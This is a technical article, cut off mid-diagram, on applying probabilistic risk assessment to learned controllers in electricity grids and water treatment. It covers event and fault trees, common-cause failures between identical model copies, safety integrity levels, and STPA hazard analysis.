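# Probabilistic risk assessment for learned controllers in critical infrastructure

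## What probabilistic risk assessment is and what learned controllers change

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a technical system will cause harm and how severe the harm will be. An analyst lists the sequences of events that could end in an accident, then estimates the frequency and consequence of each. Nuclear engineers rely heavily on PRA because reactor accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. Large failures in electricity grids, waterworks and chemical plants present much the same problem, and some operators of these systems have begun to hand decisions to learned controllers. A learned controller chooses actions using a rule produced by training on data or in simulation, rather than one written by an engineer.

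Engineers developed much of the arithmetic of PRA for pumps, valves and relays, which mostly break one at a time. Copies of a learned controller, however, make the same mistake in the same situation, and an assessor who overlooks this can underestimate a risk by a factor of a thousand.

### Three questions and two diagrams

The usual definition of risk in this field goes back to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. As the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains, they split "What is the risk?" into three questions:

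1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. What are the consequences if it happens?

Risk is written as R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}, a set of scenarios Sᵢ, each with a likelihood Lᵢ and a consequence Xᵢ. The definition requires the set to be complete, or at least to contain every important scenario. This is demanding because a scenario nobody thought of adds nothing to the total.

The likelihood is usually a frequency with an uncertainty range. An analyst might estimate that a pump fails once every ten years, with a 90% probability that the true frequency is between once every three years and once every thirty. The 90% is how confident the analyst is, given the evidence, that the pump's failure frequency falls within that range.

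As an invented example, suppose a grid operator uses a learned controller to relieve overloaded transmission lines in one region. When a line carries more current than its rating allows, the controller changes the output of generators or the switching in substations so that power takes other routes. There are 100 overloads a year, and the controller fails once in every 1,000. When it fails, the control room staff have a few minutes to act by hand, and they fail in one in ten of those cases. If they also fail, protective equipment disconnects the line.

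An event tree is a diagram that follows an initiating event, here the overload, through the success or failure of each safeguard:

```
Overload        Controller          Staff relieve       Outcome           Frequency
                relieves line?      line by hand?

100 a year --+-- yes (0.999) ------------------------- relieved          99.9 a year
             |
             +-- no (0.001) --+-- yes (0.9) ---------- relieved late     0.09 a year
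                              |
                              +-- no (0.1) ----------- line disconnects  0.01 a year
```

The analyst finds the frequency of an outcome by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by each probability along the path. The bottom path gives 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one disconnected line per century from this cause. The 0.1 has to be the chance that the staff fail *when the controller has already failed*. If a faulty measurement misled the controller and also appears on the control-room screens, the staff will fail more than one time in ten, and disconnections will happen more than once a century.

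The tree could continue past the disconnected line, since losing one line shifts its power onto others, which may overload in turn and eventually leave customers without supply. Nuclear analysts classify assessments by where they stop. According to the National Research Council, a Level 1 assessment ends at damage to the reactor core, Level 2 at the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 at injuries, deaths and economic losses. An assessment of the grid controller that ended at the disconnected line would resemble Level 1.

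The example uses two measures of unreliability. A demand is an occasion on which the controller must act correctly to prevent harm, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the controller fails on a demand drawn at random from those it will meet, which is 0.001 here. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time. At 100 demands a year, a probability of 0.001 gives a failure rate of 0.1 a year, or one failure every ten years on average. The probability of failure on demand suits equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a shutdown system, while the failure rate suits equipment that acts all the time.

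A fault tree works in the opposite direction, starting from an unwanted event and tracing it back to the combinations of faults that produce it. Suppose the grid operator wants a failure rate lower than one in ten years and installs a second controller. Engineers call this redundancy, which means having more equipment than the job needs so that the job still gets done when some of it fails. Each controller and its own computer form a channel, and we assume for simplicity that one correct command from either channel is enough.

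```
No correct command reaches the equipment
 |
 OR --+-- the shared communication link is down
      |
      +-- AND --+-- channel A fails
                |
                +-- channel B fails
```

Under the OR, either fault is enough, and small probabilities roughly add. Under the AND, both faults must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if the faults are independent. The whole benefit of the second channel depends on that independence. If the link's cable breaks, for example, both channels are cut off. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail from one shared cause. A shared cable is easy to see in a drawing of the system, but shared mistakes in the design of the channels are much harder to find.

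### Random and systematic faults

Random hardware faults come from wear, corrosion, heat and chance defects. A bearing in one pump may wear out years before the same bearing in an identical pump beside it. Nobody can predict when a particular pump will fail, but a company with thousands of pumps can count failures and estimate a rate. Assuming that pumps fail independently is a reasonable starting point, though never perfectly true, since a flood can disable two pumps in the same basement. Repair restores a failed pump to its earlier condition.

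Systematic faults come from errors in design, specification or manufacture. If a programmer gets the sign of a power flow wrong, every copy of the program has that error from the first day it runs. Replacing the computer does not help, because the new one runs the same program. All software faults are systematic, although the computer running the software can also fail at random. Hardware can have systematic faults too, such as a relay designed with too weak a spring.

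A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input, so it either fails on a given input or does not. Its failure probability is the probability that it receives an input on which it fails.

Let F be the set of situations in which the grid controller gives a wrong command. F is fixed once the program is. The operational profile, Q, is the probability distribution of the situations that the controller meets in service. The probability of failure on demand is then the total probability that Q gives to the members of F:

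p = Σ Q(x), summed over every situation x in F

Suppose the controller fails only when two particular lines are out of service while wind farms in the north run near full output, and one overload in 1,000 happens under those conditions. Then p = 0.001, even though the program is deterministic. If the company builds more wind farms in the north, these conditions become more common and p rises without any change to the code. The failure probability therefore depends on both the program and where it is used. An assessor who reuses a figure from another region implicitly assumes that the two regions produce the same mix of overloads.

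In practice nobody knows F either; if the engineers knew it, they would repair the program. The assessor's uncertainty about p is separate from the variation in the situations that arise, much as the 90% was separate from the pump's failure frequency.

### Two channels, one mistake

The case of the two channels can now be put in numbers. Leave the communication link aside, and suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. The probability that both fail on the same demand is

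P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If the channels are independent, A's failure doesn't change the probability that B fails, so the second factor is also 0.001 and the product is one in a million. At 100 demands a year, the grid operator would see one joint failure every 10,000 years on average.

If the channels are identical copies that receive the same input, A and B both fail exactly when the situation lies in F. The second factor is then 1, and the product is one in 1,000. The grid operator waits ten years, the same as with one channel. The second channel protects against a broken computer but not against a wrong decision.

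Comparing the two outputs does not help either, because identical copies give the same wrong command in any situation in F. A comparison raises an alarm only when the outputs differ, as they do when a random fault corrupts one channel.

Real pairs usually fall between these extremes, because separate sensors feed them slightly different measurements or different teams designed them. Reliability engineers often express where a pair falls with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners.

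The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan shows how assuming independence can undermine a risk estimate. The National Research Council reports that the plant's operator had estimated the frequency of core damage at about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. Its analysts had considered a loss of all electrical power, but they assessed each reactor separately and assumed that a neighbouring reactor could supply electricity. They also left out earthquakes, floods and other external events. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the whole site, and Units 1, 2 and 3 got no power from their neighbours. The analysts may have done the multiplication correctly, but multiplying the probabilities was not justified because the failures were not independent.

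### What changes when the controller is learned

Two copies of a handwritten program also fail together, and engineers have argued for decades over how to treat software in PRA. A learned controller has the same problem, but fewer of the usual remedies are available.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes reinforcement learning, the method most relevant to control. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts itself over many rounds to collect more reward. This produces a policy, which maps observed states to control actions. Once engineers freeze the policy after training, it is normally a deterministic program like any other, and its mistakes are systematic faults.

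With handwritten control logic, an engineer can compare each rule with a written requirement and sometimes find the wrong sign before anyone switches the system on. A neural network has no such rules. Its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights, none of which means "if this line is out, do that". Reviewers can inspect the training data and test the outputs, but they are very unlikely to find F by reading the weights.

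A learned controller can also fail when nothing is broken. It may extrapolate badly when it receives an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those it was trained on. A fault tree that includes only broken parts will miss this kind of failure. The National Academies point to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, which addresses systems that work as intended but encounter situations beyond their capabilities.

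Two companies that write their own software may still train their controllers on the same historical records or in the same simulator. The shared records or simulator are then a coupling factor, which is something components have in common that lets one cause affect them all, and wiring diagrams do not show it.

Event trees, fault trees and the rules for combining probabilities still apply when the controller is learned. But an assessor now has to justify giving each component a single failure probability and multiplying these along the branches.

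### Where learned controllers operate today

Most of what utilities call AI does not control equipment. Forecasting models predict quantities such as tomorrow's wind output, and advisory tools recommend actions that a person may accept or ignore. Errors in either can still cause harm, but only through the person or system that acts on the output. A closed-loop controller acts on the equipment without waiting for a person to approve each action, so it needs its own branch in the event tree.

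In their own documents, transmission grid operators report using machine learning a great deal for forecasting and advice but very little for closed-loop control. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure by Marot, Bessa and colleagues for the international power engineering association CIGRE, reports a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, conducted in late 2022 and early 2023. It examines five applications closely: renewable energy forecasting, assessment of grid stability, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. Only congestion management resembles the job in the invented example, and the brochure treats the technology mainly as help for people in control rooms. The survey is almost four years old.

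ERCOT manages about 90% of Texas's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists as current uses two forecasting tools, one for battery charge and one for large flexible loads, and a tool then in development for tracing errors behind odd market prices. Line congestion and real-time voltage control appear only in a table of possible uses across the industry. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, described its "explorations" and experiments in a November 2024 paper and listed five needs to meet before successful deployment (PJM, 2024). *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a California pilot that uses a language model to help process planned maintenance requests, which is office work, though important.

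Switzerland is the clearest exception. Its transmission operator, Swissgrid, must buy "control energy" whenever generation and consumption differ. Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, describes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* how a tool moved from advising the control room to operating automatically between January and May 2025. It now forecasts the imbalance, selects the cheapest offers and activates them, while staff monitor it and check results regularly. Steiner gives no error figures and does not say how much of the tool's decision rule came from training; it may be a learned forecast that feeds a conventional optimiser. This distinction matters less for a risk assessment than it seems, because in either case a bad forecast now leads to a bad action without anyone approving it first.

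Automatic relief of overloaded lines, the job in the example, is further off. Researchers have worked on it intensively since a 2019 competition, *Learning to Run a Power Network*. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of that work, calls the gap between test cases and real grids a significant challenge. The survey's own experiments used a small standard test network. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built with the grid operators RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO, reports that existing methods struggle with the hard physical limits and long horizons of real systems.

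Water treatment has gone further. K-water, South Korea's state water company, trains models on one to three years of plant data. According to Shin (2025), *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, the models run every one to five minutes and set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes. Shin puts the number of plants at 43. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* adds that the system switches pumps on and off. After visiting the pilot plant at Hwaseong, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government noted minimal human involvement in setting chemical doses, and AWWA, the American waterworks association, described AI running the main treatment processes. Another operator, the city of Daejeon, scheduled full operation of automatic AI dosing of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together, for May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks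 Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

It is less certain how much of this runs unattended. K-water's supplier MakinaRocks put the count at 44 plants in June 2026, but also reported that plant staff had trouble understanding the system's recommendations, which limited their trust in it and use of it. MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026) announces a product to fix this problem, so the company has some reason to stress it. The 44 plants are best read as an upper limit on the number where learned models regularly act alone.

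These water controllers also differ from the one in the grid example in how often they act. A model that runs every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and one that runs every minute makes about 526,000. If one decision in 1,000 were bad, a single process would have at least a hundred bad decisions a year. Most would do little harm if the next run corrected them, so the assessor has to consider how long a wrong dose persists. This also makes a failure rate per hour or per year the more natural measure.

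Evidence from elsewhere in industry is mixed. POWER's *No Boots on Deck?* describes a cautious approach for energy plants, in which AI works alongside conventional deterministic control logic and human operators keep final authority. A test reported in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) somewhat supports this caution. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller ran the plant for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the existing rule-based controller, and kept the heat supply slightly closer to target. Over three days on the real plant, it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the heat supply deviated from target by 3.5 kelvin against 1.1. Three days are too few to show which controller is better, but the real plant did not show the advantage that the calibrated simulator had predicted.

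Operators may well have other closed-loop systems that they have not described in public. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general complained that the public does not know how much the state's utilities use AI, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). A month earlier, New York had ordered its utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

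## Defining the controller's job, its failures and the tolerable rate

Before collecting any data, an assessor has to write down what the controller does, where it begins and ends, and what counts as failing. Otherwise, two assessors can study the same controller and disagree about how often it fails. For example, they may disagree about whether the controller failed when a faulty sensor led it to switch the wrong line, or when the right command arrived ten minutes late. Anyone who settles these points after collecting the data will be tempted to choose the definitions that give the better figure.

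### How much the controller may do alone

The same learned model can have any of three levels of authority. It may advise the control-room staff, act with approval by preparing commands that go out once a person confirms them, or act alone. The controller in the grid example acts alone.

Each level of autonomy needs a different event tree. When a person must approve each command, a wrong command does harm only if that person accepts it, but waiting for approval makes late action more likely.

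A system's label is a poor guide to its authority. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, defines a nuclear plant's control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, including the human operators. A language model that searches old incident reports is outside the loop. If someone later connects it to a tool that advises operators during a disturbance, it becomes part of the loop, and Bye argues that regulators should then treat it like any other advisory system there.

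Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in the Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, recommend matching human oversight to the possible harm. They would let unsupervised AI send outage messages to customers but not operate a transmission breaker. They suggest that a new system first run alongside human decision-makers, then act with approval, and finally act alone once its results are good enough, for example when 99% of its recommendations have proved correct. That accuracy would be far too low for the grid example, where one error in 100 means a failure every year instead of every ten years. Bye makes a similar point about nuclear control, which needs failure rates thousands of times lower than those of a system that is right 94% of the time.

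### Boundary and operating conditions

A learned model is one part of a control system. Sensors measure the grid, forecasts supply expected demand and wind output, the model chooses an action, and a communication link carries the command to the equipment. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the usual practice of calculating a safety system's failure probability all the way from the sensor to the valve or switch that moves.

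An assessor may prefer to draw the boundary around the model alone, because engineers can then test it on recorded inputs. This is acceptable if the sensors, forecasts and link each appear exactly once elsewhere in the fault tree. In the grid example, the boundary includes the measurements, the forecasts, the model, its computer and the link, but not the generators, switches or staff. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that broken equipment inside the boundary adds few failures to those caused by the model's wrong decisions.

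Restricting what crosses the boundary also helps. Bye gives the example of a learned controller that regulates the level of a tank, and argues that engineers can test such a controller for its intended use if they limit its inputs and outputs. The grid operator could likewise let its controller switch only certain substations and adjust generator output only within fixed limits.

The operating conditions are the situations in which the controller is supposed to work. Grid engineers already record these for remedial action schemes, which are conventional automatic systems that detect conditions chosen in advance and take corrective action. NERC sets reliability rules for the North American grid, and its standard *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires the owner of a new scheme to document the conditions the scheme is meant to remedy and the actions it will take. For a learned controller,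 the list might cover the range of demand, the lines that may be out of service and the measurements that must be available.

If 20 of the 100 overloads a year fall outside these conditions, the staff or a fallback controller must handle those 20. A fallback controller is a simpler one that takes over when the learned one cannot be used. A vendor can improve its controller's failure figure by narrowing the conditions, without making the grid any safer.

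### What counts as a failure

The controller can fail in four ways:

| Failure mode | In the grid example | Unit for counting |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The computer has stopped, or the model treats the overload as harmless | Per demand |
| Wrong action | The command relieves one line and overloads another | Per demand |
| Late action | The right command comes too late to leave the staff any time | Per demand |
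| Action when none was needed | The controller reroutes power on a normal day and creates an overload | Per hour or year |

Utilities in North America keep a similar list for protection systems, which disconnect faulty equipment. They report "misoperations" every quarter, and ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes how one regional body reviews the reports. In the categories set out by Texas RE, another regional body, a slow response to an electrical fault counts as a misoperation if the delay caused another element's protection to operate. This defines lateness by its effect on the grid. A broken component is not a misoperation if the protection system as a whole still worked correctly.

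Unneeded action is the easiest mode to overlook. An assessor who divides failures by demands will never count it, because there was no demand. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, separates the loss of a safety function from its corrupt operation, meaning operation at the wrong time, under the wrong conditions or in the wrong way. He writes the risk reduction that a function really delivers as

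δR(actual) = δR(max) − δR(loss) − δR(corrupt)

Here δR(max) is the risk reduction from a function that never fails. Loss of the function removes some of that reduction, while corrupt operation adds a risk that would not exist without the function. δR(max) is usually less than the whole risk, because the controller may have no action that can resolve some overloads. The assessor should record these overloads separately, since more training would not help with them.

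NERC requires planners to check, at least once every five years, what would happen if a malfunction of any single component set off a remedial action scheme. For most schemes, the grid must remain stable, with line loadings and voltages within limits and no cascading outages. But a learned controller can send a harmful command while every component works normally. An equivalent check for the grid example would have to cover every command the controller can send.

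Each time a scheme operates or fails to operate, NERC also requires the owner to help determine whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it was effective and whether it had adverse effects. The question about design is hard to answer for a learned controller because, as Lundteigen notes, the specification of an AI system is only implicit in its training data. There may be no written design to compare the response with.

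The definition of failure should therefore refer to the state of the grid. In the example, the controller succeeds if it brings the overloaded line back within its rating early enough that staff could still act, pushes no other line over its rating, keeps voltages within limits and disconnects no customers. Any other result on a demand is a failure.

### Why a good average is not enough

Developers of learned controllers usually report average reward or average prediction error. Neither gives the probability of failure.

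Suppose a developer scores each overload by the points a controller loses compared with the best possible action. Controller A relieves every overload but always moves more generation than necessary, so it loses 5 points each time. Controller B acts perfectly 999 times in 1,000 and loses 1,000 points for the one overload it fails to relieve. B's average loss is 1 point and A's is 5, so B scores better even though A never fails. A large enough penalty for failure would reverse the order, but the average would still mix cost with safety.

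How much a prediction error matters depends on where it occurs. A 3% error in the forecast flow on a line is harmless when the line is at 60% of its rating but may be decisive at 99%. Stewart and colleagues point out that a drop of 0.2 hertz in a 60-hertz system is a major event, but it is only about 0.3% of the normal value, so a model trained to reduce its average error could treat it as noise.

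These scores are still useful for comparing versions during development. For the risk assessment, the developer has to keep the result of each test case so the assessor can apply the definition of failure to it.

### Measuring the harm

Load lost, in megawatts, measures the size of an outage at one moment. Customer-hours also account for its duration. If 20,000 customers lose supply for three hours, the outage amounts to 60,000 customer-hours. Utilities often convert customer-hours into averages. SAIDI, the system average interruption duration index, divides the total by the number of customers a utility serves, while CAIDI, the customer average interruption duration index, divides it by the number of customer interruptions. For a utility with a million customers, this outage adds 3.6 minutes to SAIDI, although each affected customer lost supply for three hours.

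Loss-of-load expectation is the expected number of hours or days a year in which supply falls short of demand. Planners use it mainly to decide how much generating capacity a system needs. It is less suitable for the grid example because it counts an hour with a 10-megawatt shortfall the same as an hour with a 1,000-megawatt shortfall.

Averages and totals also don't distinguish many small outages from one huge one. NERC deals with this by considering the worst a scheme could do. A scheme is "limited impact" if it cannot cause or contribute to cascading outages, voltage collapse or similar widespread trouble, whether it fails to act or acts by mistake. Its owner may test it every twelve years instead of every six.

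Stewart and colleagues apply consequence analysis to AI more broadly. They consider eleven grid uses and ten ways to attack or corrupt a model, from a list by the software-security foundation OWASP, and rate the combinations from green, the lowest rank, to red. Their criteria include the size and duration of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment, SAIDI and CAIDI, cost, loss of data, and how hard it becomes to reason about the system. They rate predictive maintenance green, model validation yellow, fault location orange, and autonomous grid control red. They also rate the consequences of *not* using AI as moderate for autonomous grid control and high for fault detection.

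The ranking is a reasonable guide to where an assessor should spend the most effort, and it puts the controller in the grid example in the top group. It cannot show whether a risk is tolerable, because it contains no frequencies. It also has no separate column for an ordinary mistake on an unusual input, which is the main concern in the example. Stewart and colleagues warn that a use they rank as moderate could rank as high in another utility, depending on how that utility integrates it.

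### The tolerable rate in the grid example

Suppose the grid operator and its regulator decide to tolerate one uncontrolled outage in 100 years from this cause. In an uncontrolled outage, customers lose power without the operator choosing whom to disconnect. The tolerable rate is a judgement about what society will accept, so testing the controller cannot determine it. To be cautious, we also assume that every disconnection of a line after an unrelieved overload leads to such an outage.

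With 100 overloads a year, there will be 10,000 demands in 100 years, so the controller and the safeguards behind it may fail together only once in 10,000 demands. With neither in place, there would be 100 outages a year instead of 0.01. Lundteigen calls the ratio of two such rates the risk reduction factor, which here is 100 / 0.01 = 10,000.

The designer meets this target with the probabilities from the event tree, assigning 1 in 1,000 to the controller and 1 in 10 to the safeguards, which for now are just the control-room staff.

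The designer could reach the same total by dividing it differently between the controller and the staff. If the designer gave the staff no credit, the controller could fail at most once in 10,000 demands, which would be much harder to demonstrate. If the staff could be trusted to succeed 99 times in 100, a controller that failed once in 100 demands would be enough, but that success rate is a lot to expect of people with a few minutes to act. A real allocation would also reserve part of the 0.01 outages a year for unneeded actions, which the example assumes cause none.

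### Safety integrity levels

Engineers often express such targets using IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. The target depends on how often the function has to act. Lundteigen classes a function as low-demand if it faces less than one demand a year, and high-demand if it faces one or more. A function that runs as part of normal operation, such as continuous chemical dosing, is in continuous mode.

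| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

At 100 demands a year, the grid controller is in high-demand mode. Its 0.1 failures a year, spread over 8,760 hours, are about 1.1 failures per 100,000 hours. This rate is slightly too high for SIL 1, the lowest band. To meet SIL 1, the controller would have to fail less than once in about 1,140 demands.

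An assessor who used the low-demand column by mistake would place 0.001 at the edge of SIL 2 and greatly overrate the controller. The two columns roughly agree for a function that faces one demand a year, since a year is close to 10,000 hours. With 100 demands a year, the same probability of failure on demand produces 100 times as many failures.

The bands give less assurance about systematic faults than they appear to. According to Lundteigen, the calculated figures leave out some types of failure, and the standard deals with systematic faults mainly through rules about how people work. These rules cover project management, documentation, inspection, testing and programming tools, and become stricter at higher levels. They aim to make the effect of systematic faults negligible, but they provide no measure of how often such faults cause a failure. Nearly all of a learned controller's wrong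 decisions are systematic, so this approach leaves out most of what the assessor wants to know.

The grid operator cannot get the missing assurance by buying certified hardware either. Fowler points out that under IEC 61508 a SIL is a requirement for a particular safety function, not a property of a system or component. A computer's certification as suitable for SIL 2 is therefore no evidence that a model running on it makes good decisions.

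The 2010 edition is still in force and, according to Lundteigen, does not permit AI. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of part of the next edition, keeps separate tables for the two kinds of demand. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" achieved, which concerns protection against systematic faults. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

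## Finding the paths to failure and the causes they share

Once the grid operator has defined failure and set a tolerable rate, the assessor can look for ways the controller could fail. Engineers call this search hazard analysis, and every later calculation depends on its results.

### Why a list of components is not enough

Engineers traditionally search for failures one component at a time. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list every component, write down each way it can fail, and work out what that failure would do to the system. This works well for the grid controller's sensors, computer and communication link. A current sensor can read high, read low, freeze or stop reporting, and an engineer can trace the effect of each failure.

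FMEA is hard to apply inside a neural network because the network has no suitable components to list. An analyst could treat each weight as a component with the failure mode "wrong value", but no weight has a known correct value or does a job of its own. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) contrasts modern neural networks with the power grid, which engineers can divide into generators, lines and breakers whose failure rates they can combine. If the analyst treats the whole neural network as one component, the only entry is "gives a wrong command", with no indication of when or why.

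Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, traces the difficulty to the lack of a written specification. Without one, an analyst has no complete list of correct behaviours from which to derive the incorrect ones.

Chambers (2025), in slides from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, finds similar gaps in two other standard methods, both of which miss a system's dependence on its training data. One is FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are. The other is HAZOP, in which a team uses guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other" to ask what would happen if a flow or signal differed from what was intended. Adelard would still apply HAZOP's guidewords to the data passing between components. That seems right, since the guidewords work on the network's inputs and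 outputs even if they reveal little about what happens inside it.

### STPA on the grid controller

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, in which something gave a command that was unsafe in the circumstances or withheld a necessary one, whether or not any part broke. The analyst can therefore begin without looking inside the network. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) sets out five steps: define the purpose, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, explain how they could happen, and derive safety requirements.

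The purpose starts with losses, the outcomes that the grid operator wants to prevent. In the example these are an uncontrolled outage, damage to equipment, and injury to people, including crews at work on the lines. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in the worst circumstances:

- H1: a line carries more than its rating for longer than it can tolerate.
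- H2: voltage is outside its limits.
- H3: a line that a crew has isolated for repair becomes live.

A heatwave is part of the environment and a broken sensor is a cause, so neither is a hazard in this sense. Identifying H3 has already exposed a gap in the grid operator's definition of success, which covered line loadings, voltages and customers but not repair crews. The assessor should add them.

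The control structure shows who commands what, and on what information:

```
Vendor (training data, simulator, reward)
   |
   | new versions
   v
Learned controller <------ measurements, forecasts ---+
   |                                                  |
   | commands                                         |
   v                                                  |
Generators and substation switches --> line flows ----+
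   ^                                                  |
   | manual commands                                  |
   |                                                  |
Control-room staff <------ measurements, alarms ------+
```

In STPA, the control-room staff are a controller too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) defines a controller as any technical or human component that enforces a constraint. The diagram includes the vendor because *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending the control structure to the process that produced the model. An analyst who leaves out that process will not find errors in the training data. The diagram also shows that the learned controller and the staff depend on the same measurements.

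A control action is unsafe if, in a particular context, it leads to a hazard. STPA lists four ways this can happen:

| Type | In the grid example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller changes nothing while a line is over its rating and the parallel line is out for repair | H1 |
| Given when unsafe | The controller closes a switch to a line on which a crew is working | H3 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller opens one switch before closing another, and the power crowds onto a third line | H1 |
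| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller keeps a line switched out after evening demand rises, and voltage sags | H2 |

The analyst next looks for causal scenarios behind each row. In the first row, a sensor may have wrongly reported a normal flow. Or the reading may have been correct, but the training data may not have included an overload with the parallel line out. Or the controller may have sent the right command and the link lost it. Each scenario leads to a different requirement, such as a second sensor, more training cases, or an alarm when a command brings no response.

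An analyst would look for the causes of a handwritten program's failures in its control logic. For a learned controller, Senczyszyn and colleagues used experiments instead. They trained a simulated delivery drone on its whole flight, divided the flight into phases, and disturbed each phase separately. Without wind, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 runs. It succeeded in 55% of runs with a wind of 9 metres per second and in 40% at 18 metres per second. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second, where it had succeeded 95% of the time.

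The experiment found a weakness, but its conclusion is more favourable than the results justify. One failure in 20 is 50 times the rate allowed for the grid controller, and 20 runs are too few to show that a failure rate is small. The drone also violated its minimum distance of 0.25 metres in runs that counted as successes. STPA itself doesn't produce probabilities, because it assumes that an unsafe control action always occurs in the worst circumstances.

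### Causes particular to learned controllers

A checklist written for conventional equipment is likely to omit or understate five kinds of cause, so the search should cover each of them separately.

The best-known shared cause is an input outside the training data. Suppose an ice storm takes out three lines at once, a combination that never appears in the records. The controller still issues a command, extrapolating from calmer days. Adelard warns that unexpected behaviour is more likely on poorly represented inputs, such as those that arise when other components have failed. The controller is therefore more likely to fail when other equipment already has, and an assessor who multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent will underestimate the chance of both failing together.

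Corrupted measurements can mislead any controller. For example, a sensor may freeze at 90% of a line's rating while the true flow climbs to 108%. A handwritten program may contain a check for this that an engineer can read, such as a comparison of the flows into and out of a substation, but a learned controller may depend heavily on that one sensor without anyone knowing.

Differences between the simulator and the real grid cause errors that look like good decisions in training. If simulated generators can change output instantly but real ones need five minutes, the controller will learn to wait too long. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the simulator is accurate.

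The reward may also omit a constraint. If a developer rewards the controller for relieving overloaded lines at low cost but leaves out voltage, the controller may do this while letting the voltage collapse. More training with the same reward will not help. After the drone flew too close to obstacles, its developers changed the reward to penalise this.

Finally, an update may be faulty. For example, a vendor might retrain the model to handle a new wind farm, and the new version might mishandle a winter pattern that the old one managed. Engineers can often correct conventional software by changing only a few lines of code, but Adelard points out that retraining changes a model's behaviour across all inputs, and that nobody can predict the effect except in the simplest models.

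### From shared causes to events in the fault tree

Each of these causes does more damage if it affects two channels at once. The assessor therefore checks everything the channels share for a single failure that could affect them both. A coupling factor such as "shared training data" is a condition, not an event, so it has no probability of failure. To include it in the fault tree, the assessor has to rewrite it as a basic event, which is an event that is not broken down further.

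| Coupling factor | What the two channels share | Basic event |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copies of one model | The model gives a wrong command in this situation |
| Training data | The grid operator's historical records | Both models err on a situation the records lack or misreport |
| Simulator | One model of the grid | Both commands break a real limit that the simulator omits |
| Forecast feed | One wind forecast | A wrong forecast misleads both models |
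| Base model | One large pretrained model that both developers adapted | An inherited flaw survives both adaptations |
| Vendor | One team and its habits | Both rewards omit the same constraint |
| Update channel | One server that installs new versions | A faulty version reaches both channels |

Adelard would count the requirements as a possible shared cause of failure. If the grid operator gave two vendors the same incomplete description of the job, both products may have the same omission. Adelard also doubts that small differences in training, such as presenting the data in a different order, reliably make controllers diverse, because their effect is unpredictable.

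The rows overlap. Two copies with the same weights also share their training data and simulator, so the first row already includes the wrong commands that come from either source. Counting those commands again in later rows would overstate the risk. The later rows matter most when the models differ.

The algebra shows why these events are important. Let A and B be failures that affect only one channel each, and C a shared cause. Both channels fail when

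(A or C) and (B or C) = (A and B) or C

The second channel protects against A and B but does nothing about C, which has moved out from under the AND gate:

```
No correct command reaches the equipment
 |
 OR --+-- the shared communication link is down
      |
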